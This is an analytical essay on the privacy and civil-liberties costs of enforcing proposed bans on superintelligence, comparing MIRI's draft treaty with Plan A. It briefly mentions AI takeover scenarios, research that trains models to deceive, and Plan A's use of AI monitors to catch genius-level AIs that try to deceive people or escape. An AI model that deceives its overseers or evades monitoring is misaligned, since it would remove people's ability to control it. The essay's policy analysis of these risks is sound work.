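# Surveillance and civil-liberties costs of enforcing a ban on advanced AI

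## What enforcing a ban would require governments to watch

A ban on advanced AI would be a law or treaty forbidding anyone to build artificial intelligence above a certain level of ability. Proposals usually target superintelligence, a still theoretical form of AI that would be much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most would leave ordinary AI products legal. No ban is in force anywhere. To enforce one, governments would have to find out who is building AI systems, on which machines and for what purpose. They could do that only by collecting records on companies, researchers and perhaps the public. The loss of privacy and freedom would depend largely on which records they chose to collect.

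### Who has asked for a ban

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The proposal would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures, according to the institute's newsletter. Signatories include eight Nobel laureates, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The accompanying text lists the loss of civil liberties among the dangers of superintelligence. Concern for civil liberties is therefore a reason to support the ban, but also to worry about how it would be enforced, which the statement does not address.

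In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI work until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After the pause, developers would file plans with the department before starting work and get its approval before public release, Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier systems, the most capable ones, "at all stages of the lifecycle", according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The House and Senate versions went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and neither has become law. Sanders plans to revive the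 legislation when the new Congress convenes in January, TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to the opening lines of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, it would "establish monitoring and control powers" as well as impose the ban. It is a private members' bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. There are also two detailed international designs: a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, and Plan A, under which the United States and China would share the monitoring of their data centers.

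These texts do not all ban the same thing. The 2025 statement is about AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar set the bar lower, at systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and they include any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. To apply that last part, an inspector would have to judge what a model could become as well as what it does now.

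### Why enforcement starts with hardware

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous computation on data until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Typing a question into a chatbot triggers inference on a model that the company trained months earlier.

Proposals for a ban set limits on the computation used to train a model, because officials can count it in advance. Measuring the model's capabilities would be better, but it is hard to do in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, argues that a halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, and that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations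 the chips perform. The American bill's pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its theoretical peak. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 300 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, and four thousand would need about a month. In practice they would take longer, since chips rarely run near their peak. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so four thousand would cost roughly $125 million, not counting a building or electricity. Because chips differ in power, rules usually measure hardware in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent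 is the amount of hardware that can do the work of one H100.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, recommends computing power as a point of control for several reasons. Frontier AI requires it, and officials can measure it or withhold it. The machines that provide it take up space and use power, so outsiders can detect them. It also comes from very few sources, with the Taiwanese company TSMC making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Algorithms and data are just as necessary but much harder to monitor or withhold, because an engineer can memorize a new training method and anyone can copy a file without the owner noticing.

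Hardware is only a proxy for capability, though. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year, so a fixed limit on chips gradually permits more capable systems, and the falling cost of training could eventually bring personal computers under the rules. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors facing a determined state might have to monitor even relatively small data centers. A regime that began by watching a few giant facilities would therefore have to add smaller ones or watch the people who invent the algorithms.

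### Five things a government can watch

Chips are the most obvious thing for governments to watch. A government could keep a register of every AI chip, with its owner and address. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version, in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. In a high-tech version, the verifier works out each chip's position from the time that signals take to travel between the chip and servers in known places. An official with access to the register could see, for example, that a university department bought forty chips in March and sold ten of them in June. Most registered owners would be companies and institutions, and a location system would only need to reveal roughly where a chip is.

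Governments could also monitor data centers, which house chips by the thousand, through electricity consumption, photographs, construction records and on-site inspections. A year of power readings from one building would show when the operator expanded and how busy the machines were, which would be useful to competitors and foreign militaries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about location and capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Cameras that guard the chips also film individual technicians.

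Many developers rent all their chips from cloud providers, companies that sell computing over the internet, so a ban that covered only chip owners would miss them. In one arrangement the UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the provider would confirm the notification before granting access. The board compares the provider's role to that of airlines, which check passenger lists, and banks, which check identities to prevent money laundering. The resulting records might show that a named founder rented two thousand chips for six weeks and paid from a particular account, so the provider and the government would know about her project before her competitors did.

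The computations themselves are the most sensitive of the five objects, and monitoring them can collect content or only metadata. Content is what a communication or computation says, while metadata is information about it, such as who made it, when, where and how large it was. A meter that measures a chip's power use and data traffic collects only metadata, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that such devices cannot show what is being computed. Scher and Thiergart consider a method that does handle content, in which a verifier re-runs part of a declared job to check the owner's account of it. If a hospital had trained the model on its own files, that content could include patients' records.

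Collecting metadata is usually less intrusive than collecting content, but metadata can still be revealing. Someone who sees only the dates and durations of a person's calls to a cancer clinic can infer a good deal about that person. Metadata may also not be enough to enforce a ban. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to classify a chip's activity from power consumption alone if a state were trying to cheat, and they suggest that temporary access to the code would help. A government that starts with metadata will therefore have a continuing reason to ask for content.

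Whether the monitoring covers training or inference matters even more. Monitoring training affects a limited number of developers, while monitoring inference affects everyone who uses a chatbot and can expose whatever they type, including questions about debts or symptoms that they have asked nobody else. A ban on training can leave those conversations alone as long as no existing model is dangerous to run. Once one is, Scher and colleagues argue, governments must also control inference, by more invasive means. By that reasoning, a ban adopted late would intrude more on the public's privacy than the same ban adopted early. This argument for haste comes from people who want the ban anyway, but the point about who would be monitored does not depend on their view of the danger.

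Governments would also have to watch researchers, because the draft treaty restricts some research as well as chips, in case better algorithms can substitute for chips. The evidence would come from interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. An interviewer's notes might record that an engineer worked on a more efficient training method until May and discussed it with two former colleagues, whose names would then also be in the file. The group is small, which Scher and colleagues estimate at thousands or tens of thousands of people, but the records would cover their ideas and acquaintances, which a count of chips does not reveal.

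Governments cannot choose freely among these methods, because most of the more discreet ones are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of research first, and that physical inspection and other forms of access can often be used instead. Experts cited by the UN board range from optimists, who think chip-based verification between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, to people who think it impossible. A ban that took effect soon would have to rely more on inspectors and informants than a later one might.

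### Three kinds of cost

The most obvious harm is loss of privacy, which occurs when someone obtains information that a person or company had kept to themselves, whether or not anything happens afterwards. The founder whose information is in the cloud provider's file has lost some privacy even if no official ever opens it.

Monitoring can also chill speech and research, as people give up lawful activity for fear of how a watcher might interpret it. This effect is hard to measure because nobody records the papers that went unwritten. It probably grows with vague rules and heavy penalties, and the American bill has some of each. Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, Roll Call reports, include the capacity to deceive humans. Some safety researchers train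 models to deceive so that they can study deception. They would want to know whether the department considered that a violation, and a cautious student might choose another topic.

Finally, records give power to whoever holds them. An agency that knows who has chips and what they are for can choose whom to inspect. If it also issues licenses, as the UN board suggests a notification system might allow, it can deny computing power to a company or university that has displeased the government. It can do both without reading anyone's messages. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarians could misuse parts of their own scheme, including the tracking of researchers, though they think an unrestrained race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

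An enforcement measure that does little harm of one kind can do a lot of another. A national chip register would expose few individuals to embarrassment but could give a government a great deal of control over an industry. Scanning chatbot conversations would take some privacy from millions of people. Interviewing a few thousand engineers might mainly damage research.

### Mission creep and the four questions

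Mission creep is the use of a power or a dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it. Tax inspectors might ask for the chip register, or police for the cloud customers' files, and each request might be reasonable in itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of things that AI verification could cover includes whether a system is used in a particular industry, such as healthcare or finance, which has little to do with stopping superintelligence. Lowering the computation threshold would bring more people under observation, but for the original purpose, so it is not mission creep. The American bill openly provides for such adjustments every year.

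Anyone judging a monitoring system, whether its object is chips or telephone calls, can ask the same four questions:

1. Whom do the officials watch? The answer should include bystanders, such as a cloud provider's other customers, as well as the intended targets.
2. What do they record? Content and metadata differ here, and so do a record that stays on the owner's premises and one that goes to a central database.
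3. What else could someone do with the record? The test is what the data would permit, since the law that limits its use today may change.
4. Could a later government undo it?

The fourth question matters especially for AI because the proposed bans are meant to last. Sanders and Casar want theirs to be permanent, and Scher and colleagues describe a halt that might continue for decades. Legislators can repeal a statute quickly and workers can take down cameras, but a tracking device built into a chip stays there for as long as the chip is in use. A database is gone only when every holder has deleted its copy, and under a treaty whose members inspect one another, some of those holders would be foreign governments.

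## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and whom it would monitor

MIRI's technical governance team published its draft treaty in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with commentary. Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the daily work of counting chips, checking training runs and deciding which research to forbid. The agreement would have no end date.

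### The limits

Under the draft, developers could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need advance approval and would be monitored, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Companies have released many of these openly, so governments could no longer stop people from using them, but could limit how much people improve them. Several well-known models of 2025 took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban training runs of a size that was ordinary when it was drafted.

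The draft treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a facility that its government has declared to the coalition and that inspectors can enter. Chips would count as a group if they share a building or if fast connections link them. Smaller groups could stay where they are.

The limit on hardware slows training on unmonitored chips. Someone with sixteen unmonitored H100s could pass the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years of uninterrupted work to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. These times rest on Scher and colleagues' assumption that a skilled team, using low numerical precision, would get about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second out of each H100. Sixteen would then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second and reach 10²² in 625,000 seconds.

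Very few individuals own sixteen H100s, and the threshold was set there partly to leave hobbyists alone. But a well-funded university lab has a cluster of about that size, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, so a professor with a good grant could easily need to register.

### Finding the chips

Governments would have 120 days to find and register every group of chips above the limit. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips, and wait for the Technical Body to approve the transfer. Even broken chips would stay under control until officials had certified their destruction.

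Owners would keep their clusters, but they would have to move smaller ones to a shared, monitored site and use them over the internet. A university lab would lose its machine room, and whoever ran the new site could see when the lab was busy.

Some owners would not come forward. An appendix covers methods for locating their chips, which vary with the size of the cluster. The table below combines the paper's estimates of how dangerous each size is, when governments would have found it, and which methods would be very useful to domestic authorities.

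| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for finding it | Methods rated very useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites and aircraft, interviews |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, compensation for owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
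| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, compensation for owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

A satellite photograph of a giant data center shows very little about any individual. To find the smallest clusters, governments would depend on police work, with officers posing as chip dealers and infiltrating smuggling networks. They would also watch repair shops, because people could use repaired chips to build an unregistered cluster. Investigators looking for clusters of any size could go through several years of sales records, including universities' purchases, and interview the technicians who install cooling systems. Governments would watch more people when looking for smaller clusters, and most of those people would have done nothing wrong.

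The most intrusive searches would therefore be for the clusters that take longest to become dangerous. The paper justifies these searches on the grounds that a determined group could combine many small clusters into a large one. It also estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The treaty gives governments 120 days to find the smallest clusters, but the appendix gives them two years, so the police work would probably continue long after the legal deadline.

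Inspectors might also visit every aluminum smelter and desalination plant to make sure that nobody had secretly converted one into a data center, since these plants use about as much electricity as a large data center does. Owners of single chips would mostly avoid monitoring. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but the paper rejects a register of every chip. It suggests, however, bundling location tracking with security updates, so an owner would have to either reveal a chip's location or run it without those updates.

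### Watching what the chips do

The rules for medium-sized training runs (10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP) would give officials access to content. Before each run, the developer's government would have to report all the code and training data to the Technical Body. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The Technical Body could then request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if anything in it looked worrying.

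Scher and colleagues recognize that training data can include health records, banking data, trade secrets and classified material. Staff would view it under supervision, a log would record who had seen what, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. These are sensible precautions against theft, but a hospital group that trained a diagnostic model on its own files would still have to open them to international officials unless it obtained one of the draft's exemptions for medical technology.

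Registered data centers would be under continuous observation, whatever they were doing. The draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare the jobs they ran, and officials could rerun some of them to check. If the Technical Body could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Future chips might also contain a mechanism that lets the Executive Council disable them remotely. This would give two governments power over computers that a third country's hospitals and newspapers may depend on.

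Military and intelligence data centers could be monitored less intrusively, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. The authors admit that this might look unfair. Civilian operators, who hold fewer dangerous secrets, would also receive the most visits from inspectors.

Chatbot users would keep their privacy for now, because the draft does not require anyone to read their conversations. That choice is based on a judgment from August 2025 that running the models available then could not do much to bring superintelligence closer. Governments would have to reassess this for the models that exist when they sign.

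### Banned research

Restrictions on chips would not stop all research on better AI methods. About two-thirds of recent improvements in these methods came from experiments that needed less computing power than 16 H100s, according to early research that MIRI cites in a follow-up post on covert projects. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a durable halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power.

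The draft therefore restricts work on making general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, and on training it outside monitored sites. It also restricts the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The Technical Body would label each activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work, but their government would monitor it and let the Technical Body review it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

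The draft treaty's research ban extends to speech. States would have to prevent prohibited research and could not assist it in any way, and the listed forms of assistance include teaching, supervising and publishing. A lecture course on efficient training methods, which many universities now offer to anyone who enrolls, could become illegal, as could a paper describing a new method, even if no one had run the method on a chip.

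Researchers would also have trouble knowing which work was restricted. In the same follow-up post, published a day after the treaty, MIRI conceded that it did not yet have a good, specific definition of restricted research. The draft relies on words such as "significantly" and "materially", and the head of the Technical Body could change the boundary immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk. A researcher who was unsure could ask for a ruling, but asking would also tell the authorities that her work was close to the boundary, so many researchers would probably choose another subject.

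Some of that caution would be intended. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with publication and funding, because most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed, and because pushing dangerous research outside accepted social norms would help. The ban would therefore work partly through chilling effects, which are usually an unwanted by-product of surveillance. This makes the vagueness of the boundary more serious, because people would also abandon research that nobody meant to discourage.

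The paper cites American precedents for restricting technical knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even if its creator works for a private company and has never seen a government file. Nobody knows whether this "born secret" doctrine is compatible with the First Amendment. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The case might have reached the Supreme Court, but the government dropped it. American law also allows agencies to forbid inventors to disclose their own inventions, and until 1996 arms-export rules restricted the private development of cryptography. These examples show that a democracy can suppress technical knowledge for decades without settling whether it has the right to. AI would be a harder case because the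 relevant know-how is already widespread in the private sector.

### Tracking the researchers

To enforce the research ban, an agency in each country would maintain "awareness of and relationships with" scientists in neighboring fields. American and Chinese officials could interview anyone who used to work on a restricted topic or now worked on an adjacent one. They could also monitor where these people were employed and place auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. The records would show what each person worked on, for whom, and when they changed jobs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would add the researchers' whereabouts.

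How many people would this affect? Behind the overall estimate of thousands or tens of thousands, the authors give detailed figures that cover a much wider range:

- Hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.
- About 5,000 are technical staff at the top AI companies.
- About 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences.
- About a million work for the relevant hardware companies.
- Several million, and perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI.

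Whom the treaty would monitor depends on what counts as an adjacent field. In a follow-up post, MIRI suggests that governments might concentrate on 500 named people. It guesses that progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate if all of them stopped, and describes these numbers as gut estimates. If they are roughly right, stopping the people on a short list would prevent most of the progress, but a government that found the remaining third too fast would have to keep adding names.

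People would be listed because of what they know, and in many cases because of work that was legal when they did it. The draft provides no way to get off the list. Someone who published on training methods in 2024 and now teaches high school would still count as a former researcher. The draft also gives interviewees no right to refuse or to bring a lawyer. It does allow the researcher's own government to supervise the interview and prevent misconduct by the foreign officials, but a scientist in an authoritarian country would then have to answer questions about her colleagues in front of the state that can imprison her.

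Freedom of association would suffer as well. An agency looking for secret projects would want to know who left a job and who went with them. If five colleagues resigned in the same month to open a restaurant, the agency would have to verify their reason for leaving. Researchers could avoid this scrutiny by not staying in touch with former colleagues, and the ban on "facilitating collaboration" in prohibited work would give them another reason to do so.

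The penalties, which Scher and colleagues expect may need to be severe, would add to the pressure. In a footnote, they propose that states consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also mention gentler precedents. After the Cold War, an international center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills, and in 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous genetic experiments. Paying people or asking for their cooperation would require keeping fewer files on them, but it would probably not stop the most determined.

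### The intelligence agencies

Inspectors and interviewers might miss a secret government project, so the treaty would also rely on spying. Member states would use satellites, aircraft, intercepted signals and cyber operations to check on one another, and would promise not to obstruct this monitoring or hide anything from it. Spying on non-members would be voluntary but encouraged. The targets would be suspected AI projects, but intercepted signals also reveal whom the suspects talk to. Countries would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search anyone who left it. Insiders who reported violations would get protection and an offer of asylum.

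The United States and China would also each run a separate verification effort, and the Technical Body would have to give them everything it received, unfiltered. If a laboratory in Toronto registered its chips with the Canadian government, agencies in Washington and Beijing would get that information too, along with reports of any interviews. Scher and colleagues accept this because neither power would trust a neutral body to do all the checking. The arrangement makes the treaty more credible to the two governments but reduces the privacy of everyone whose information they would share.

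### Would a race be worse for liberty?

Besides the tracking of researchers, the paper concedes another risk, that governments could misuse centralized AI infrastructure and the monitoring of training runs. It accepts that risk because, if a race led a company to build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, those owners could gain unrivaled economic, military or technological power. Control might rest with one to ten people, with minimal public oversight and few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give societies time to build better institutions first.

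This argument has considerable merit. A parliament can repeal an inspection law, but nobody could vote out a group with a decisive and permanent advantage over every army and police force. But the comparison favors the treaty only if such an outcome is reasonably likely. For it to happen, someone has to build a superintelligence, it has to obey its owners, and no rival can have a comparable one.

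The condition about obedience is awkward for Scher and colleagues, because they think developers are not on track to meet it. If they are right, a race would more probably end in human extinction, and rule by ten people would be a comparatively good outcome. Extinction, their main reason for wanting a halt, would also end liberty. But a reader unconvinced by that danger would have to judge the argument from tyranny separately, and might find tyranny less likely than Scher and colleagues suggest. The treaty would also leave existing AI in use, including for the mass surveillance and propaganda that they list among the technology's dangers.

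Suppose, using invented numbers, that a race carries a 10% risk of permanent tyranny and the treaty, with its registers and interviews, carries a 2% risk. The treaty is then much better for liberty. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is far off, or that several competing companies would have it at once, might put the risk from a race at 1%. In that case the treaty is worse for liberty, though it could still be worth having for safety. Even if the risk from a race is 10%, being better than a race would not justify the original treaty if a version with fewer interviews would stop superintelligence just as well at a risk of 1%.

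The paper rejects less demanding plans mostly on the grounds that they would fail to prevent superintelligence. It does not compare designs by how intrusive each would be. Critics should take the danger seriously, as the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues, and people who do will tolerate a lot of inspection. They can still ask whether a particular interview or database is necessary.

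Some evidence suggests that a less intrusive version is possible. In the sibling draft, the international agency would keep the details of declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas in MIRI's version it would pass them to Washington and Beijing. Inspectors could also rely more on physical limits. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could prevent training with less need for a record of every job. Another option would be to destroy the chips. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose useful AI services. That is a reasonable choice, but it means that part of the monitoring exists to keep those services running and cannot be justified by survival alone.

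A ban adopted today need not be particularly invasive, according to *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a reply to critics on the same book's website. It compares the effect on an average person's life with that of controls on nuclear weapons technology. This seems fair for people outside the field, provided governments act before ordinary laptops become powerful enough to matter, but it is too optimistic about the effect on AI researchers.

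Monitoring could also become more intrusive. In a follow-up post, MIRI predicts that if mild measures did not give other countries enough confidence, governments would find more invasive ones, a situation it calls "verification at gunpoint". It adds that the list of approved AI methods, which the draft applies to medium-sized training runs, could in principle cover everything anyone does with a chip.

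### The safeguards

Scher and colleagues say that safeguards against misuse, such as multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and transparency, are likely to be available where governments gain new powers at home. They mention these safeguards in a single sentence, so the detail has to come from the treaty's articles.

The draft treaty's most developed safeguard is multilateral control. The United States and China would both have to agree to any surprise inspection, and no country would face more than twenty a year. These limits protect states from each other but do little for a citizen whose own government misuses the system, because only states can raise a dispute under the treaty and the draft creates no court or complaints office for individuals.

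The authority is fairly narrow in some places. The draft exempts applied research, for example, and requires inspectors to leave data on the premises. But it leaves many details, including how officials would monitor approved training runs, to unwritten annexes.

Transparency is the weakest of the three. Reports on researchers would go to the Executive Council, and the public would have no right to see them. To protect personal information, the authors suggest borrowing the rules that intelligence agencies use when they share secrets, under which the agency that supplied a document decides who else may read it. They note that these rules can keep documents even from oversight bodies. For example, a legislator investigating an agency's misuse of an interview file might need that agency's permission to read it.

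None of the articles sets a date for deleting records or forbids governments from using them for taxation, immigration or ordinary policing. The Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years and could amend the treaty by consensus. A country could leave with a year's notice if it first gave up or disabled its large chip clusters, but the remaining members could keep whatever they had learned about its citizens.

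## Plan A: shared monitoring of American and Chinese data centers

The other detailed design is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either an AI takeover or a global dictatorship. Plan A is a year-by-year story about how the United States and China could avoid both, which the group offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, a deal between the two countries delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

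Plan A would slow AI down without halting it. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training and selling models, under a ceiling on capability that both governments would raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s the governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans, and AI systems at that level would help researchers work out how to build a superintelligence safely. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. But this growth would make the privacy problem larger, because more and more of the world's work would pass through machines that two rival governments monitor. MIRI's treaty would leave the world with roughly the AI it has now.

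### How the deal would work

Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's writing but is not a named author, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). First, the two governments would order the few companies that design or make AI chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, to sell new chips only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. Buyers would have to register, admit inspectors and get permission before reselling a chip.

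Officials would also look for the chips that companies had already sold. Most of these are in giant data centers, which are hard to hide, and the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC would lead officials to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that officials could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Alexander. The plan is designed for the worst case, in which a government has hidden the rest on purpose and is using them to train a military AI. The group calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to give that government a decisive advantage.

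Because Plan A can tolerate a small hidden share, it would spare the public some policing. MIRI's draft calls for sting operations against clusters as small as sixteen chips, but under Plan A governments could probably leave a stray cluster alone for years. The 98.5% is an estimate of something no government has tried, though. If inspectors found only 90%, the hidden share would be more than six times as large, and the governments would have a strong reason to search harder.

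The two countries would move the chips they had found to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could enter. A university with a rack of AI chips would presumably have to move them out of its own machine room, as under MIRI's draft.

Network taps at the whitesites would copy the data passing through the cables. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the work to check whether machines that should be answering customers were secretly training a new model. The taps are at the center of the privacy dispute because the cables in a data center that runs a chatbot carry people's questions and the chatbot's answers. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop.

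Eventually, cryptographic software in the chips would let either government halt the other's machines at any time. Until that software was ready, they would use cruder switches. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, describes one version in which the United States puts almost all its data centers in Mongolia and the American chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China. A country that caught the other cheating could shut down the other's AI industry and would expect the same in return. The plan's name for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Either government could disable chips alone under Plan A, whereas MIRI's draft would let Washington and Beijing each veto a decision to disable them remotely.

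MIRI's proposal would forbid researchers to publish certain methods, while Plan A would require companies to publish theirs, which would mean giving up their trade secrets. Data centers that train AI would also report basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, to a public database. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader asked for penalties on spreading new methods and for security clearances for the people who know them. One co-author replied that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks and are generally bad anyway, but was open to a stricter version if politicians ever wanted one. Under Plan A as it stands, a professor could go on teaching efficient training methods, and governments would have less reason to keep files on her and her former colleagues.

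Regulators could still forbid a line of work. In an episode of the story set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, in which an AI keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators are alarmed, and the president and Xi Jinping yell at each other until both countries agree to a ban. Training practices disappear everywhere once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers them unsafe. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), cites this episode as evidence that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. A member of the team that wrote the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. This reply doesn't answer the objection, which also matters for privacy because the two leaders could bargain over who may read what in the same way.

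Finally, the United States and China would stop companies from producing new open-weight models after 2030. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it in private. In a second post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander points out that nobody would search people's computers for old models. He also doubts that companies would still be giving models away by then, since the latest already cost more than $100 million to train and those of 2030 might cost $10 billion. He is right that the ban would need little surveillance of its own, but it would make the taps harder to avoid, because people who distrusted them would have no other way to use an up-to-date model.

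### How much AI use would stay private

Plan A includes a privacy promise for some consumer services. AI companies would follow a policy of zero data retention, which means they would not store users' requests or the answers. *Is it Actually a Deal?* reports three tiers, each with a worldwide cap on the hardware that may run under it. The middle tier has "probabilistic" zero data retention, which presumably means that a provider would keep a random sample of requests and delete the rest.

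The table gives the caps as the essay reports them. The other columns are calculated from these caps, assuming that they are separate, companies use each one in full, and the world has eight billion people.

| Retention rule | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of all three | Hardware per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% | One for every 80,000 people |
| Probabilistic | 100 million | 0.1% | One for every 80 people |
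| No protection | 100 billion | 99.9% | About 12 each |

Full protection would therefore cover about one millionth of the computing. One of the plan's authors replied to the essay, did not dispute these figures, and offered to make the protected share much larger.

With a millionth of the computing, the protected tier could still handle far more than a millionth of the conversations. Ordinary chat needs far less hardware than an AI that works for days on an engineering problem, and the essay says that only comparatively weak models would run in the tier. Suppose that one H100 running a small model produces 2,000 words a second across all its users, a round number chosen for illustration. A hundred thousand H100s could then give everyone on Earth about 2,000 words a day. A question about a rash might well stay private, but a company that asked a more capable model to go through its accounts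 probably would not have that protection, nor would a novelist who wanted the best available editor.

The promise of zero data retention would also have to bind whoever operates the taps, since a tap makes its own copy of the data regardless of what the AI company stores. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes one way to keep the content from inspectors, who would receive only signed cryptographic fingerprints of the data while the operator keeps the originals "for as long as needed" in case of a challenge. This would keep Chinese inspectors from reading an American user's requests, but someone would have to store those requests, which zero data retention rules out. The protected tier would therefore need either a very short deadline for challenges or a different kind of check.

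Critics have paid less attention to the plan's use of AIs as monitors. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that once AIs reach the level of human geniuses, AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything these genius-level AIs did and refer anything suspicious to human monitors. The purpose is to catch an AI that is trying to deceive people or escape, which investigators could hardly do without a record of its actions. This may be why the plan gives strong models so little privacy. But an AI's actions include its work for customers, so if a law firm used one to prepare a defense, a foreign AI might read the draft as it was written.

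The monitoring would extend beyond data centers. The participating countries would confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones and monitor those zones heavily, both to prevent an arms race in economic growth and to stop anyone from turning new medical technology into weapons. People who worked there might be monitored even if they never handled an AI chip.

### The case against the taps

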